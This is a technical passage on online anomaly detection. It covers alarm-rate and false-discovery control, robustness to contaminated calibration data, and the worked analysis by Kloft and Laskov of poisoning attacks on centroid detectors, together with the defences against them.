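A detector can also have low regret because every comparator is poor. In an experiment by Neyshabouri and Kozat, normal data formed three clusters and the anomalies lay between them. A single Gaussian fitted to the normal data peaked near the anomalies and gave them some of the highest likelihoods.

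| Density model | Average log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree mixture | 2.17 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3.06 | 0.84 |
| Kernel density estimator | 3.02 | 0.57 |
| Single Gaussian | 3.09 | 0.27 |

The last three models predicted normal data about equally well, but their AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.27, where 0.5 is chance. The decision-tree mixture had by far the lowest log loss but detected anomalies no better than the Gaussian mixture. A filter that competes with the best single Gaussian could have almost no regret here and still rank most anomalies as more normal than the normal data.

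An attacker can exploit the filter's ability to adapt. FHTAGN updates its model with every observation, whatever its label. Suppose that after 10,000 observations the model gives a 1% probability to a server contacting an unknown address, and an attacker then causes this contact in every later observation. With steps of 1/√t, the predicted probability passes 50% after about 70 observations, and the event no longer looks unusual. With steps of 1/t, this takes about 9,800 observations, but the model adapts to legitimate changes just as slowly. The log loss falls as the model learns to predict the attack, so learning the attack counts as good performance under the regret bound.

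The labels must also be truthful, because the bound counts disagreements with the labels, not with the facts. In the example with a step size of 0.01, suppose the threshold is at 0.5 and attacks score 0.4. Ten false reports that the resulting alarms were harmless lower the threshold to 0.4, and the detector stops flagging the attacks. If only alarms get labels, nothing raises the threshold again. If every observation gets a label, the damage is limited. In the rescaled example, k false labels increase the bound on true mistakes from 1,000 to at most 1,000 + 3k, because each one adds up to 2 to the hinge loss of the perfect threshold and can hide one real mistake. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove a related result for a method that adjusts a threshold to control its long-run error rate. They guarantee that the threshold stays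 within an interval that widens in proportion to the number of flipped reports.

Regret compares thresholds on the recorded sequence, although a different threshold might have led the attacker to act differently. Suppose a fraudster tries a few payments in January and gives up if the bank blocks them, but continues all year if the detector misses them. Regret counts the recorded payments that the best fixed threshold in hindsight would have caught, but not the fraud it would have deterred. Policy regret instead uses the loss each alternative would have had if the attacker had reacted to it. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Arora and colleagues that no learner can generally keep policy regret growing more slowly than T against adaptive adversaries with unlimited memory.

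Stronger results are possible if the attacker's behaviour is more predictable. In *Learning from Acceptance* (2026), the learner announces a threshold in each round, an adversary responds to it, and the learner sees only whether the submitted data passed. The learner does not know the adversary's aims in advance, but its regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The proof relies on a structured relationship between the threshold, the probability of acceptance and the resulting error, and an attacker who changes strategy over time need not follow it.

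## Controlling the long-run alarm rate on arbitrary sequences without feedback

A team can count a detector's alarms even when nobody labels them. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) can use this count to keep the long-run alarm rate near a target on any sequence. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced ACI in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for prediction intervals, where the true value later reveals each error. In anomaly detection without labels, alarms take the place of errors.

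### A controller that reacts to its own alarms

ACI flags an observation if its score is above the 1 − αₜ quantile of recent scores. The level αₜ starts at α₁ and changes after every observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − aₜ)

Here α is the target alarm rate, γ is the step size, and aₜ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. An alarm lowers the level, which raises the threshold. Each observation without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly. The detector flags nothing when the level is below 0 and everything when it is above 1.

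The level therefore cannot fall further once it is below 0, or rise further once it is above 1. Each update changes it by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T observations cancels all the intermediate levels (a telescoping sum) and leaves

α_final = α₁ + γ(αT − A)

where A is the number of alarms. The alarm rate thus differs from the target by exactly (α₁ − α_final)/(γT), which gives

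|A/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof does not depend on any property of the scores, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses each score after seeing the threshold. With α, α₁ and γ all equal to 0.01, the bound is 100/T. The same argument gives separate bounds for too many and too few alarms.

| Observations | Target number of alarms | Guaranteed range | Largest error in the alarm rate |
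|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 to 102 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 to 1,002 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 to 10,002 | 0.0001 |

After 10,000 observations the error can still be as large as the target itself.

The upper limit is useful under drift. In the earlier Gaussian example, a fixed threshold raised 9,200 false alarms per 100,000 normal observations after the normal mean rose by one standard deviation. ACI with these settings can raise at most 1,102 alarms in any stretch of 100,000 observations, whatever its level at the start.

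Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. Over two-year windows, its error rate varied no more than it would if errors were independent and each had a 10% probability. The error rate of a method with a fixed level moved far from the target on several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI stayed much closer to the target than its bound requires, which allows a gap of 36 percentage points over the first 500 trading days.

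### Alarms are not false alarms

Without labels, ACI flags about a fraction α of the observations, whether or not the stream contains anomalies. With the settings in the table, a healthy stream of 100,000 observations produces at least 900 false alarms. If a stream of the same length contains 50 anomalies, at least 850 alarms are false even if the detector catches every anomaly. If it contains 5,000 anomalies, the detector can raise at most 1,002 alarms, so it misses at least 3,998 anomalies, or about 80%.

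The bound limits false alarms, because they cannot outnumber all alarms. But it cannot make alarms rarer when there are no anomalies or more frequent when there are many. A constant alarm rate makes most sense under the top-tail definition, which classes 1% of observations as anomalies.

A burst of anomalies quickly raises the threshold. Suppose the level is 0.01 when 50 attacks arrive in a row. The first alarm lowers the level to 0.0001 and the second lowers it to −0.0098, after which the detector flags nothing for about 98 observations. It therefore catches at most two of the 50 attacks, however high they score. With γ = 0.001 it could catch up to 11, but the bound on the alarm rate would be almost ten times looser. The attacks also enter the window of recent scores and raise the quantiles computed from it.

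If someone checks every alarm, the team can set aₜ to 1 only after a false alarm. Genuine anomalies then no longer raise the threshold through the update. The level still cannot fall below −γ, so the number of false alarms is at most αT + 2 with the settings above. But on a healthy stream every alarm is false, so this version behaves exactly like plain ACI and still raises at least 900 alarms per 100,000 observations. Like the feedback-driven thresholds of the previous section, it also depends on honest and prompt labels.

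### A rule that ignores the data

A detector that flags every hundredth observation, regardless of their values, has an alarm rate within 1/T of 1%. This is a tighter bound than ACI's 100/T, but the detector catches only about 1% of anomalies unless their timing happens to follow its schedule.

Papers on prediction intervals cite the same kind of rule as a cautionary example. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, note that alternating between the empty set and the set of all possible values satisfies ACI's bound. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a cycle among its baselines. A random version, which flags each observation with probability α, even has the right alarm probability at every step.

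*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses the random version to motivate a stricter measure, which adds up the expected distance between α and the error probability of the set in use at each step. The random rule always uses a set with an error probability of 0 or 1, so its expected distance is 2α(1 − α) per step, which totals 198 over 10,000 steps when α = 1%. A detector using the right quantile would score 0.

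Regret also exposes the data-ignoring rule. The usual loss for learning a quantile is the quantile loss, which for a threshold q and a score s is

(1 − α)(s − q) if s ≥ q, and α(q − s) otherwise.

If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and α is 1%, the best fixed threshold is 0.99, with an average loss of 0.00495. Raising an alarm on every hundredth observation is equivalent to using a threshold of 1 for 99 observations and 0 for the next. This rule's average loss is 0.0099, twice as high, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

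A version of ACI that updates the threshold instead of the quantile level is gradient descent on this loss. Its regret in this example is at most about 0.99√T if the step size is chosen to suit the length of the stream. That bound rules out the data-ignoring rule after about 40,000 observations. But the quantile loss treats the scores of anomalies like any others, so low regret means only that the threshold tracks a quantile of the whole stream.

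### Why a good long-run rate does not imply low regret

*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that Gibbs and Candès proved their bound directly rather than from the regret of gradient descent. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, explain the difference with a condition they call gradient equilibrium. A learner satisfies it if the average slope of its losses at the points it chose approaches zero. For the quantile loss, the slope is α − 1 after an alarm and α otherwise, so equilibrium means the long-run alarm rate is α.

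Neither equilibrium nor low regret implies the other. The every-hundredth rule is in equilibrium but has high regret. Conversely, if every score is 0.5 and the threshold approaches 0.5 from above, the average regret goes to zero but the detector never raises an alarm.

Gradient descent can reach equilibrium with a constant step size if the losses push the learner back whenever it moves too far. ACI has this property because it flags nothing when its level is below 0 and everything when its level is above 1. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) connects gradient equilibrium to an older problem in game theory, in which a player tries to steer an average payoff into a target set whatever the opponent does. For ACI, the payoff is aₜ − α and the target is zero.

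### Guarantees for every interval

A method can have low regret over a whole stream and still do badly on part of it. In a stream of a million observations, a regret of √T is 1,000, which is enough for a large loss on every observation in a stretch of 1,000. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore bound the strongly adaptive regret, which is the highest regret on any interval of a given length k. Their method, SAOCP, keeps it to order √k, up to logarithmic factors, for all lengths at once, and √k is about 32 when k = 1,000.

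SAOCP starts a new copy of an online learner at every observation. Most copies run briefly, but a few run for long periods, and the number running at once grows only logarithmically with the length of the stream. The method averages their thresholds, giving more weight to copies that have performed well. In experiments on forecasting and on image classification under shift, it kept error rates in short windows closer to the target than earlier methods did, and its prediction sets were smaller.

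Without labels, an anomaly detector that adapts quickly to local data can miss most of a long attack. If the target alarm rate is 1% and an attack lasts 1,000 observations, the best threshold for that interval in hindsight flags only about 10 of them. A method with low regret on the interval will therefore soon treat the attack as ordinary data.

### Smaller steps on a stable stream

A constant step size keeps the threshold moving even when the distribution never changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that the alarm probability then returns to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. The proof assumes i.i.d. data, a fixed scoring model and a rational α. In the paper's worked example, two alarms in quick succession are enough to bring the probability to 0, while a probability of 1 is extremely rare when the steps are small.

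They let the step size ηₜ shrink over time and update the threshold directly. For scores between 0 and B, the alarm rate on any sequence differs from α by at most

(B + η₁) / (η_T · T)

If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as ηₜ = t^(−0.6), the threshold also converges to the true quantile on i.i.d. data, provided this quantile is unique. For continuous scores, the alarm probability at each step then approaches α. The every-hundredth rule does not have this stronger guarantee.

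Smaller steps weaken the guarantee for arbitrary sequences. With B = 1 and ηₜ = t^(−0.6), the bound after 100,000 observations is 0.02, compared with 0.001 for a constant step of 0.01. With the shrinking steps, the bound takes about 180 million observations to reach 0.001. Smaller steps also make the threshold slower to adapt to change. After a million observations, lowering it by 0.1 takes about 40,000 observations without an alarm, compared with 1,000 for a constant step of 0.01. The team can increase the step size again when it suspects a change. A more general version of the bound still goes to zero if these increases are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too quickly.

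### Adaptive p-values for sensor data

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) adapts p-values instead of controlling the alarm rate directly. Its method, W₁-ACAS, measures how far each reading is from a pretrained model's forecasts and computes a weighted conformal p-value from past forecast errors. Every ten readings, it adjusts the weights so that recent p-values are closer to uniform. The final score is the median p-value from forecasts made 1 to 15 steps ahead.

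The false-alarm guarantee for W₁-ACAS comes from Barber and colleagues and includes their extra total variation terms. Their theorem requires weights that do not depend on the data, but W₁-ACAS learns its weights from past scores, so the theorem does not fully cover it.

The table gives averages over seven groups of benchmark data, with Chronos as the forecasting model. Calibration error measures the gap between the chosen p-value threshold and the actual false-alarm rate.

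| Method | False-alarm rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| W₁-ACAS | 7.7% | 0.025 |
| Conformal p-values with fixed calibration | 11.1% | 0.038 |
| Gaussian model of the errors | 12.3% | 0.075 |

The experiments used labels to choose the best threshold for each method, so a team that set a target in advance would get different false-alarm rates. Results also varied widely between datasets. Martinez Gil and colleagues observe that the method detects the start of an anomalous stretch and then adapts to it, which reduces the number of alarms. This suits teams that need only one alarm per incident, but the later p-values no longer show that the incident is continuing.

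### Spending a budget on false discoveries

Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, lets a detector raise few or no alarms on a healthy stream. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) requires a whole batch of p-values. Online methods test each p-value as it arrives by allotting it part of an error budget, as Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*.

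At time t, the detector flags the observation if its p-value is at most αₜ. A normal observation raises an alarm with probability at most αₜ, so the sum of these thresholds limits the expected number of false alarms. LORD, a standard method, keeps

α₁ + … + α_T ≤ α · max(number of alarms, 1)

where α is now the FDR target. Every test uses up part of the budget, and every alarm after the first adds α to it. With a target of 10%, ten alarms pay for thresholds that add up to 1. If thresholds never fall because of an extra alarm and the p-values of normal observations are independent of all the others, this rule keeps the FDR at or below α.

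Rare anomalies make any FDR target hard to meet. In the earlier example, with 50 anomalies among 100,050 observations a day and Gaussian scores with means 0 and 3, a fixed threshold must be about 4.47 to keep false alarms to one in ten. The detector then catches three or four of the 50 anomalies. The corresponding p-value is about four in a million, and a conformal method needs about 250,000 calibration scores to reach it.

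Online methods also suffer from what statisticians call alpha-death, in which their thresholds shrink towards zero the longer they go without an alarm. With a starting budget of 0.05 and LORD's default schedule, the threshold after 100,000 observations without an alarm is about one in 70 million. An anomaly from the Gaussian example then has only a 0.5% chance of being flagged.

Rebjock and colleagues keep the alarm threshold from shrinking to zero by giving old decisions less weight. They multiply the weight of past alarms by a factor δ below 1 at each step and control a smoothed false discovery rate (FDR), which adds a constant η to the weighted number of alarms. The threshold never falls below αη(1 − δ), which is 0.001 when α = 10%, η = 1 and δ = 0.99.

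The smoothed FDR can be low even when most alarms are false. At a threshold of 0.001, the detector in the example raises about 100 false alarms a day and catches about 23 anomalies, so roughly 80% of its alarms are false. The smoothed FDR can still be 10% or less, because most of the time there are no recent alarms and it is close to zero.

In simulations, Rebjock and colleagues found the same trade-off. As anomalies became rarer, standard methods stopped detecting them, while the versions with forgetting kept detecting them but raised more false alarms. On data from computer servers, where 4.16% of time points were anomalous, neither kind of method matched the ordinary FDR target closely, though both came closer to the target for the version of FDR that forgets old decisions.

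*Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) compared several rules on New York taxi passenger counts. Its own method raised 201 alarms inside the labelled anomalous periods, while two other online rules, LORD++ and LOND, raised 178 and 137. These counts do not measure the false discovery rate, because they leave out alarms outside the labelled periods.

### Independence and clean calibration data return

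Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, apply BH to a moving window of recent p-values instead of keeping a budget. Controlling the FDR in each window does not control it over the whole sequence. Suppose BH runs at 10% on 1,000 separate windows of 100 observations, which together contain 50 anomalies. At least 950 windows have no anomalies, and BH raises a false alarm in about 95 of these. Even if it finds all 50 anomalies, about two thirds of its alarms are false.

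Their solution is to run BH at a lower level α′. If anomalies make up a share π of the stream and the window contains m observations, a simple formula is

α′ = α / (1 + (1 − α)/(mπ))

and the calibration set should contain m/α′ − 1 scores, or a larger set from the same formula with m replaced by a multiple of m. For α = 10% and m = 100, this gives 1,899 scores if 1% of observations are anomalies and 18,999 if 0.05% are. The formula assumes that the detector finds practically all anomalies. The theorem also requires an i.i.d. mixture of normal observations and anomalies, and calibration scores that all come from normal data. It controls the FDR in the limit of an infinitely long stream.

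In practice, the detector has to use its own decisions to choose which past observations are normal enough for calibration. Krönert and colleagues compared this approach with calibration on observations known to be normal. They tested independent data and two kinds of dependent data. For the dependent data, they first removed the estimated dependence.

| Data | FDR target | FDR, known normal data | FDR, detector's own decisions |
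|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 19% | 41% |
| Autoregressive | 20% | 19% | 41% |
| Changing variance | 20% | 20% | 44% |
| Independent | 10% | 12% | 32% |
| Autoregressive | 10% | 11% | 33% |
| Changing variance | 10% | 13% | 31% |

They attribute the excess to errors in the calibration set. The detector missed almost no anomalies in these runs, so its false alarms are the likely cause. Removing normal observations with high scores from the calibration set makes later normal observations look more unusual, which leads to further false alarms.

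Dependence between p-values can also break the guarantee. Rebjock and colleagues allow each p-value to depend on the previous L, but their method delays the budget gained from each alarm by L observations and controls a modified FDR, the ratio of expected false alarms to expected alarms. Protection against arbitrary dependence requires a stricter correction. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides BH's thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 12 for a batch of m = 100,000.

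*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of this correction on traffic data with a 5% FDR target. Plain BH had an FDR of 7.2% on artificial anomalies and 8.9% on real events. The correction reduced these figures to 4.1% and 3.8%, while the share of anomalies detected fell from 76% to 72%.

When normal behaviour changes abruptly, the calibration data have to change too. In *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection*, Krönert, Hattab and Celisse (2024) estimate the change points and score each observation against its own phase. If the current phase is too short for calibration, they add scores from similar earlier phases. They prove FDR control under ideal conditions with independent observations. Their method can revise recent decisions when its estimate of a change point changes, so it may withdraw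 an alarm after an operator has acted on it.

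## Limits on what poisoned training data can do

Most of the false-alarm guarantees so far rely on a clean sample of normal data. An attacker who can poison that sample may be able to make the detector miss anomalies or overwhelm its operators with false alarms. The possible damage depends on how much of the data the attacker controls, whether the attacker can remove normal observations as well as add bad ones, and how the detector uses the data.

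### Two models of contamination

In the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964, every observation in a fixed training set is an independent draw from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the normal distribution, Q is any other distribution and ε is the contamination fraction. The observations that come from P are still a fair sample of normal behaviour. This model suits accidental contamination and attackers who can add data but cannot touch the rest.

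In the stronger replacement model, an adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces a fraction ε of it with any values. The adversary can choose which normal observations to delete, so the remaining ones may no longer be a fair sample.

An attacker can cause false alarms by corrupting the calibration scores. The earlier detector has 999 of these scores and flags new scores above the tenth highest, for an average false-alarm rate of 1%. If 20 of the 999 scores are bad and very low, but the other 979 are a fair sample, the rate rises only to 10/980, or 1.02%. If the attacker can instead replace the 20 highest scores with low ones, the threshold falls to what was the 30th highest score, and the rate triples to 3%. In large samples, the worst-case rate is α/(1 − ε) under Huber's model, which covers the first case, and α + ε under the replacement model, which covers the second.

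### The mean and the median

Under either model, even a small contamination fraction can move the mean by any amount. If 5% of a standard Gaussian sample consists of bad readings of 1,000, the mean moves from 0 to 50.

The median barely moves. If all the bad readings are very high, the median of the whole sample is the point m where 0.95 · Φ(m) = 0.5, with Φ the Gaussian distribution function. This gives m = 0.066, and making the bad readings more extreme does not change it. Under the replacement model, the attacker can also delete readings from below the median, which raises the limit to 0.126. The shift in the median stays bounded as long as less than half of the data are bad.

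No other estimator can guarantee an error below 0.066 under Huber's model, even with unlimited data. Two Gaussians with means 0.132 apart overlap so much that 5% contamination can make their data distributions identical. An estimator has to give the same answer in both cases, so its answer is at least 0.066 away from one of the means.

This accuracy is enough to place a threshold if the normal scores are known to be Gaussian with standard deviation 1. With 2% contamination, the median of a large sample is off by at most 0.026, so a threshold 2.326 above that median has a false-alarm rate between 0.93% and 1.07%. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the median gives no information about where the top 1% of normal scores begins.

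### Robust estimation in many dimensions

The median becomes less useful when each observation has many measurements. If bad points are high in every measurement, they shift each of the d medians by 0.066 standard deviations, which moves the centre by 0.066√d. With 10,000 measurements, that is 6.6 standard deviations. Statisticians have long known of estimators that avoid this growth, such as the Tukey median, but these are hard to compute in high dimensions. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this trade-off and notes that the usual shortcuts work poorly in high dimensions.

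Discarding distant points does not prevent an attacker from shifting the estimated mean. If each observation consists of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian measurements, an ordinary observation lies about 100 from the true mean. An attacker can place 5% of the data at distance 100 in one direction, which moves the sample mean by 5 even though none of these points is unusually distant.

Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and colleagues found fast algorithms for such cases, starting with *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). One of their approaches, filtering, works because bad points that move the mean far also increase the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance in the attacked direction rises from 1 to about 476. Bad points at distance 2 would raise it to only 1.14, but they would move the mean by only 0.1. The algorithm finds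 the direction with the highest variance, removes points that lie far out along it, and repeats until no direction has suspiciously high variance.

For Gaussian data with a known covariance matrix, the error in the mean is at most of order ε√log(1/ε), even under the replacement model. For ε = 5% this is about 0.09 standard deviations before constants, regardless of how many measurements each observation has. The algorithm works for any bad points, but only if ε is small enough and the normal data have a known kind of distribution. If the team knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible guarantee is of order √ε, or about 0.22 before constants. The sample must also be large. Even with clean data, estimating the mean to within 0.05 takes about 4 million observations when each has 10,000 measurements.

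These guarantees cover the centre and spread of normal data, but a false-alarm rate of 1% depends on the extreme tail. If more than 1% of the sample is contaminated, every score in the top 1% may come from contaminated points.

### Blinding a calibrated threshold

An attacker who wants to hide anomalies can insert extreme scores into the calibration set. In the example with 999 scores and α = 1%, the detector flags a new observation only if at most nine calibration scores are at or above its own. If 20 of the scores (2%) are extreme, the tenth highest is one of them, so the detector flags no observation that scores below them.

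Smaller numbers of bad scores also raise the miss rate. The next table uses the earlier Gaussian example, with normal scores centred on 0 and anomaly scores centred on 3. Each miss rate is for a threshold with the stated false-alarm rate.

| Extreme scores among the 999 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 34% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 100% |

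A stricter false-alarm target makes this attack easier. At α = 0.1%, the detector flags only scores above all 999 calibration scores, so one extreme calibration score is enough to stop it from detecting anomalies.

### When false-alarm control survives

In this attack the false-alarm rate falls, so the original guarantee still holds. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out when contamination has this effect. In their setting, the calibration set contains n₀ independent draws from the normal distribution and n₁ outliers, and n is the total. If K is the expected number of outliers that score above the threshold, their main bound can be written as

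false-alarm rate ≤ (α(n + 1) − K) / (n₀ + 1)

The proof extends the ranking argument for clean data. At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 scores, including the new one, can lie above the threshold. Each outlier above the threshold takes one of these places, leaving fewer for normal scores. A new normal observation is equally likely to have any of the n₀ + 1 normal scores, so its probability of scoring above the threshold is at most the number of remaining places divided by n₀ + 1.

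The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below α if at least a share α of the outliers score above the threshold. For α = 1%, that is one outlier in 100, so even a weak detector usually meets the condition. Bashari and colleagues warn that contamination can raise the false-alarm rate if outliers score lower than normal data, but the bound allows only a small increase as long as the normal scores are still a fair sample. With 20 low-scoring outliers among 999 scores, K is 0 and the bound is 1.02%, as under Huber's model. If an attacker can delete high normal scores, the remaining ones are no longer a fair sample and the bound does not apply.

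### Recovering missed anomalies with a few labels

Removing the highest calibration scores would lower the threshold and catch more anomalies, but some of those scores come from normal data. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person checks the m highest scores and removes only the confirmed outliers. They prove that if m is at most α(n + 1), the false-alarm rate is at most the limit for untrimmed data, calculated with the outliers that remain, plus 1/(n₀ + 1). For α = 1%, meeting this condition while checking 50 scores requires at least 4,999 calibration scores.

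The experiments used three tabular datasets and six image datasets. In each image experiment, photographs from one standard collection were normal and images from another were outliers. The training and calibration data had the same contamination fraction. The table shows averages over the image datasets, with a target false-alarm rate of 1% and 50 labels. The last two columns give the share of outliers detected relative to the share detected with the untouched calibration set.

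| Contamination | False alarms, untouched set | False alarms, top scores removed without checking | False alarms, Label-Trim | Relative detection, Label-Trim | Relative detection, perfectly clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 | 1.96 |

When the 50 labels are used for a small, clean calibration set, a detector with a 1% target never raises an alarm, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 scores is about 2%. Label-Trim recovered nearly all of the lost detections at 1% and 3% contamination but fewer at 5%. One reason is that a scoring model trained on more contaminated data is worse at placing outliers in the group that people check.

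An attacker can still defeat the version that the theorem covers. With 999 scores and α = 1%, the theorem allows ten labels. If the attacker has inserted 20 extreme scores, a person can find and remove ten of them, but the other ten still keep the detector from detecting anomalies. Checking 20 scores would remove them all but exceeds the theorem's limit. In experiments on sensor data from the space shuttle, labeling more scores than the theorem allows did not push the false-alarm rate above the target. Bashari and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nobody had designed the outliers to cause harm.

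### Dragging a running mean

A detector that keeps learning after deployment gives an attacker more opportunities, because every new observation can become training data. The centroid detector is simple enough for exact calculations. It flags any observation farther than a fixed radius r from the mean of the training data. It discards flagged observations and adds the rest to the training data.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target input that lies outside this sphere. Sending the target now would raise an alarm, so the attacker first sends points that the detector accepts and that pull the centre towards the target. The best such point lies on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the target. If the target starts at distance 3r from the centre, the centre has to move by 2r before the detector accepts the target.

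Blaine Nelson first analysed this attack in a 2005 master's thesis, and Nelson and Anthony Joseph followed with a paper in 2006. Their bounds apply to a detector that never discards accepted data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give an alternative proof. If the detector starts with n normal points, the k-th attack point has a weight of 1/(n + k) in the new mean, so it moves the centre by at most r/(n + k). After i attack points, the displacement D, measured in radii, satisfies

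D ≤ 1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Reaching a displacement of D therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. The number grows exponentially with D because every accepted point makes the mean harder to move.

A detector that never forgets also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes. Kloft and Laskov therefore study detectors with a fixed window of n points, in which each new point replaces an old one. In the simplest version, the detector subtracts one average point instead of an actual observation. Every attack point then moves the centre by up to r/n, so that

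D = i/n

under the best attack. If the detector removes a random point instead, the same formula gives the expected displacement.

The usual sliding window removes the oldest point first. A direct calculation shows that it is less secure than the other two versions, although Kloft and Laskov consider all three about equally insecure. At first, the removed points are normal ones near the original centre, so each replacement moves the mean further than removing an average point would. The table shows how many attack points are needed for n = 1,000 if the attacker sends all the data.

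| Displacement in radii | All data kept | Average point removed | Oldest point removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | about 170 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | about 1,160 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | about 2,670 |

Keeping all the data helps greatly against distant targets but hardly at all against targets just outside the sphere.

Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that removes the point nearest to the new one, which keeps the training data varied. In simulations with 100 training points and 2 to 100 measurements per point, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and it grew faster with more measurements. When there were many measurements, this rule was less secure than removing an average point.

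### When the attacker sends only part of the stream

Normal traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose each new observation comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise normal, with the original centre as its mean. For the detector that removes an average point, an attack point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii, and a normal point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore follows

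E[D_new] = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) · E[D_old] + ν/n

and rises towards the level at which the two forces balance:

E[D] ≤ ν / (1 − ν)

The limit is about 0.053 radii at ν = 5%, 0.25 radii at ν = 20%, and one radius at ν = 50%, however long the attack lasts. A larger window slows the attack but does not change the limit.

Contamination of 5% can move an ordinary mean any distance, but this detector discards everything outside the sphere, so any bad point it keeps is at most one radius from the current centre. The displacement can still be large. For 10,000 independent Gaussian measurements, r is a little over 100 standard deviations, so 0.053 radii is more than 5 standard deviations.

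The limit applies to the average displacement, so an attacker can wait until the centre happens to be further out. With n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, Kloft and Laskov's variance bound allows a standard deviation of about 0.024 radii, almost half the limit. With n = 100,000 it falls to about 0.0024, so a larger window makes the displacement more predictable.

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts every normal observation. In practice, once the sphere has moved far enough, some normal observations fall outside it and no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a cap α, the system stops the attack by restoring a safe earlier state. The limit then becomes

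E[D] ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The detector can now lose up to a share α of normal observations, which weakens the backward pull. The lost observations tend to lie on the side away from the target, so the remaining ones are on average slightly closer to it. The formula accounts for both effects. With ν = 5% and α = 1%, the limit rises from 0.053 to about 0.063.

Both limits hold only if the normal data have a fixed mean and lie within the original sphere, and if the team fitted that sphere to clean data. The attacker may know the algorithm, the training data and the current centre, but can only add points. The limit with a false-alarm cap also requires normal data to be symmetric along the attack direction. If normal behaviour drifts, its mean moves too, and the original centre is no longer the right place to return to.

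The proofs also work after a mapping φ like the one in the OCSVM, except that the symmetry assumption can fail. An attacker may be unable to construct a real input that maps to the ideal point in the mapped space. In that case, the bounds err on the side of safety by overstating what the attacker can do.

### Testing the limits on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded at a research institute in Berlin. A later version with the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2012), gives more detail. They drew 2,950 requests at random from the 145,069 recorded over ten days. They also used a standard security-testing toolkit to collect 69 attack requests from 20 known exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

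In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all new data. The detector used a window of 250 requests and removed the nearest point. To make it accept an exploit, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the training data.

They then calculated the critical traffic ratio for each exploit, which is the lowest ν at which the displacement limit reaches the exploit. For an exploit D radii outside the sphere, this ratio is D/(1 + D). With the sphere fitted to 1,000 normal requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the critical ratio ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% across the 20 exploits. Simulated attacks with the nearest and farthest exploits agreed with the predictions.

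| Exploit | Distance outside the sphere | Critical traffic ratio | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

These ratios come from the formula without a false-alarm cap. In a separate experiment, Kloft and Laskov found a cap of 0.5% practical because normal operation rarely triggered it. With that cap, the more cautious formula guarantees safety on average only up to ratios of 5.0% and 14.8%.

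Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying such a share of the traffic would be very expensive on a highly visible site. It may not be on a smaller site with 100,000 normal requests a day, where a 5.5% share is about 5,800 attack requests, or one every 15 seconds. Kloft and Laskov also caution that a limit on the attacker's share is a passive defence, since the team does not control how much traffic an attacker sends.

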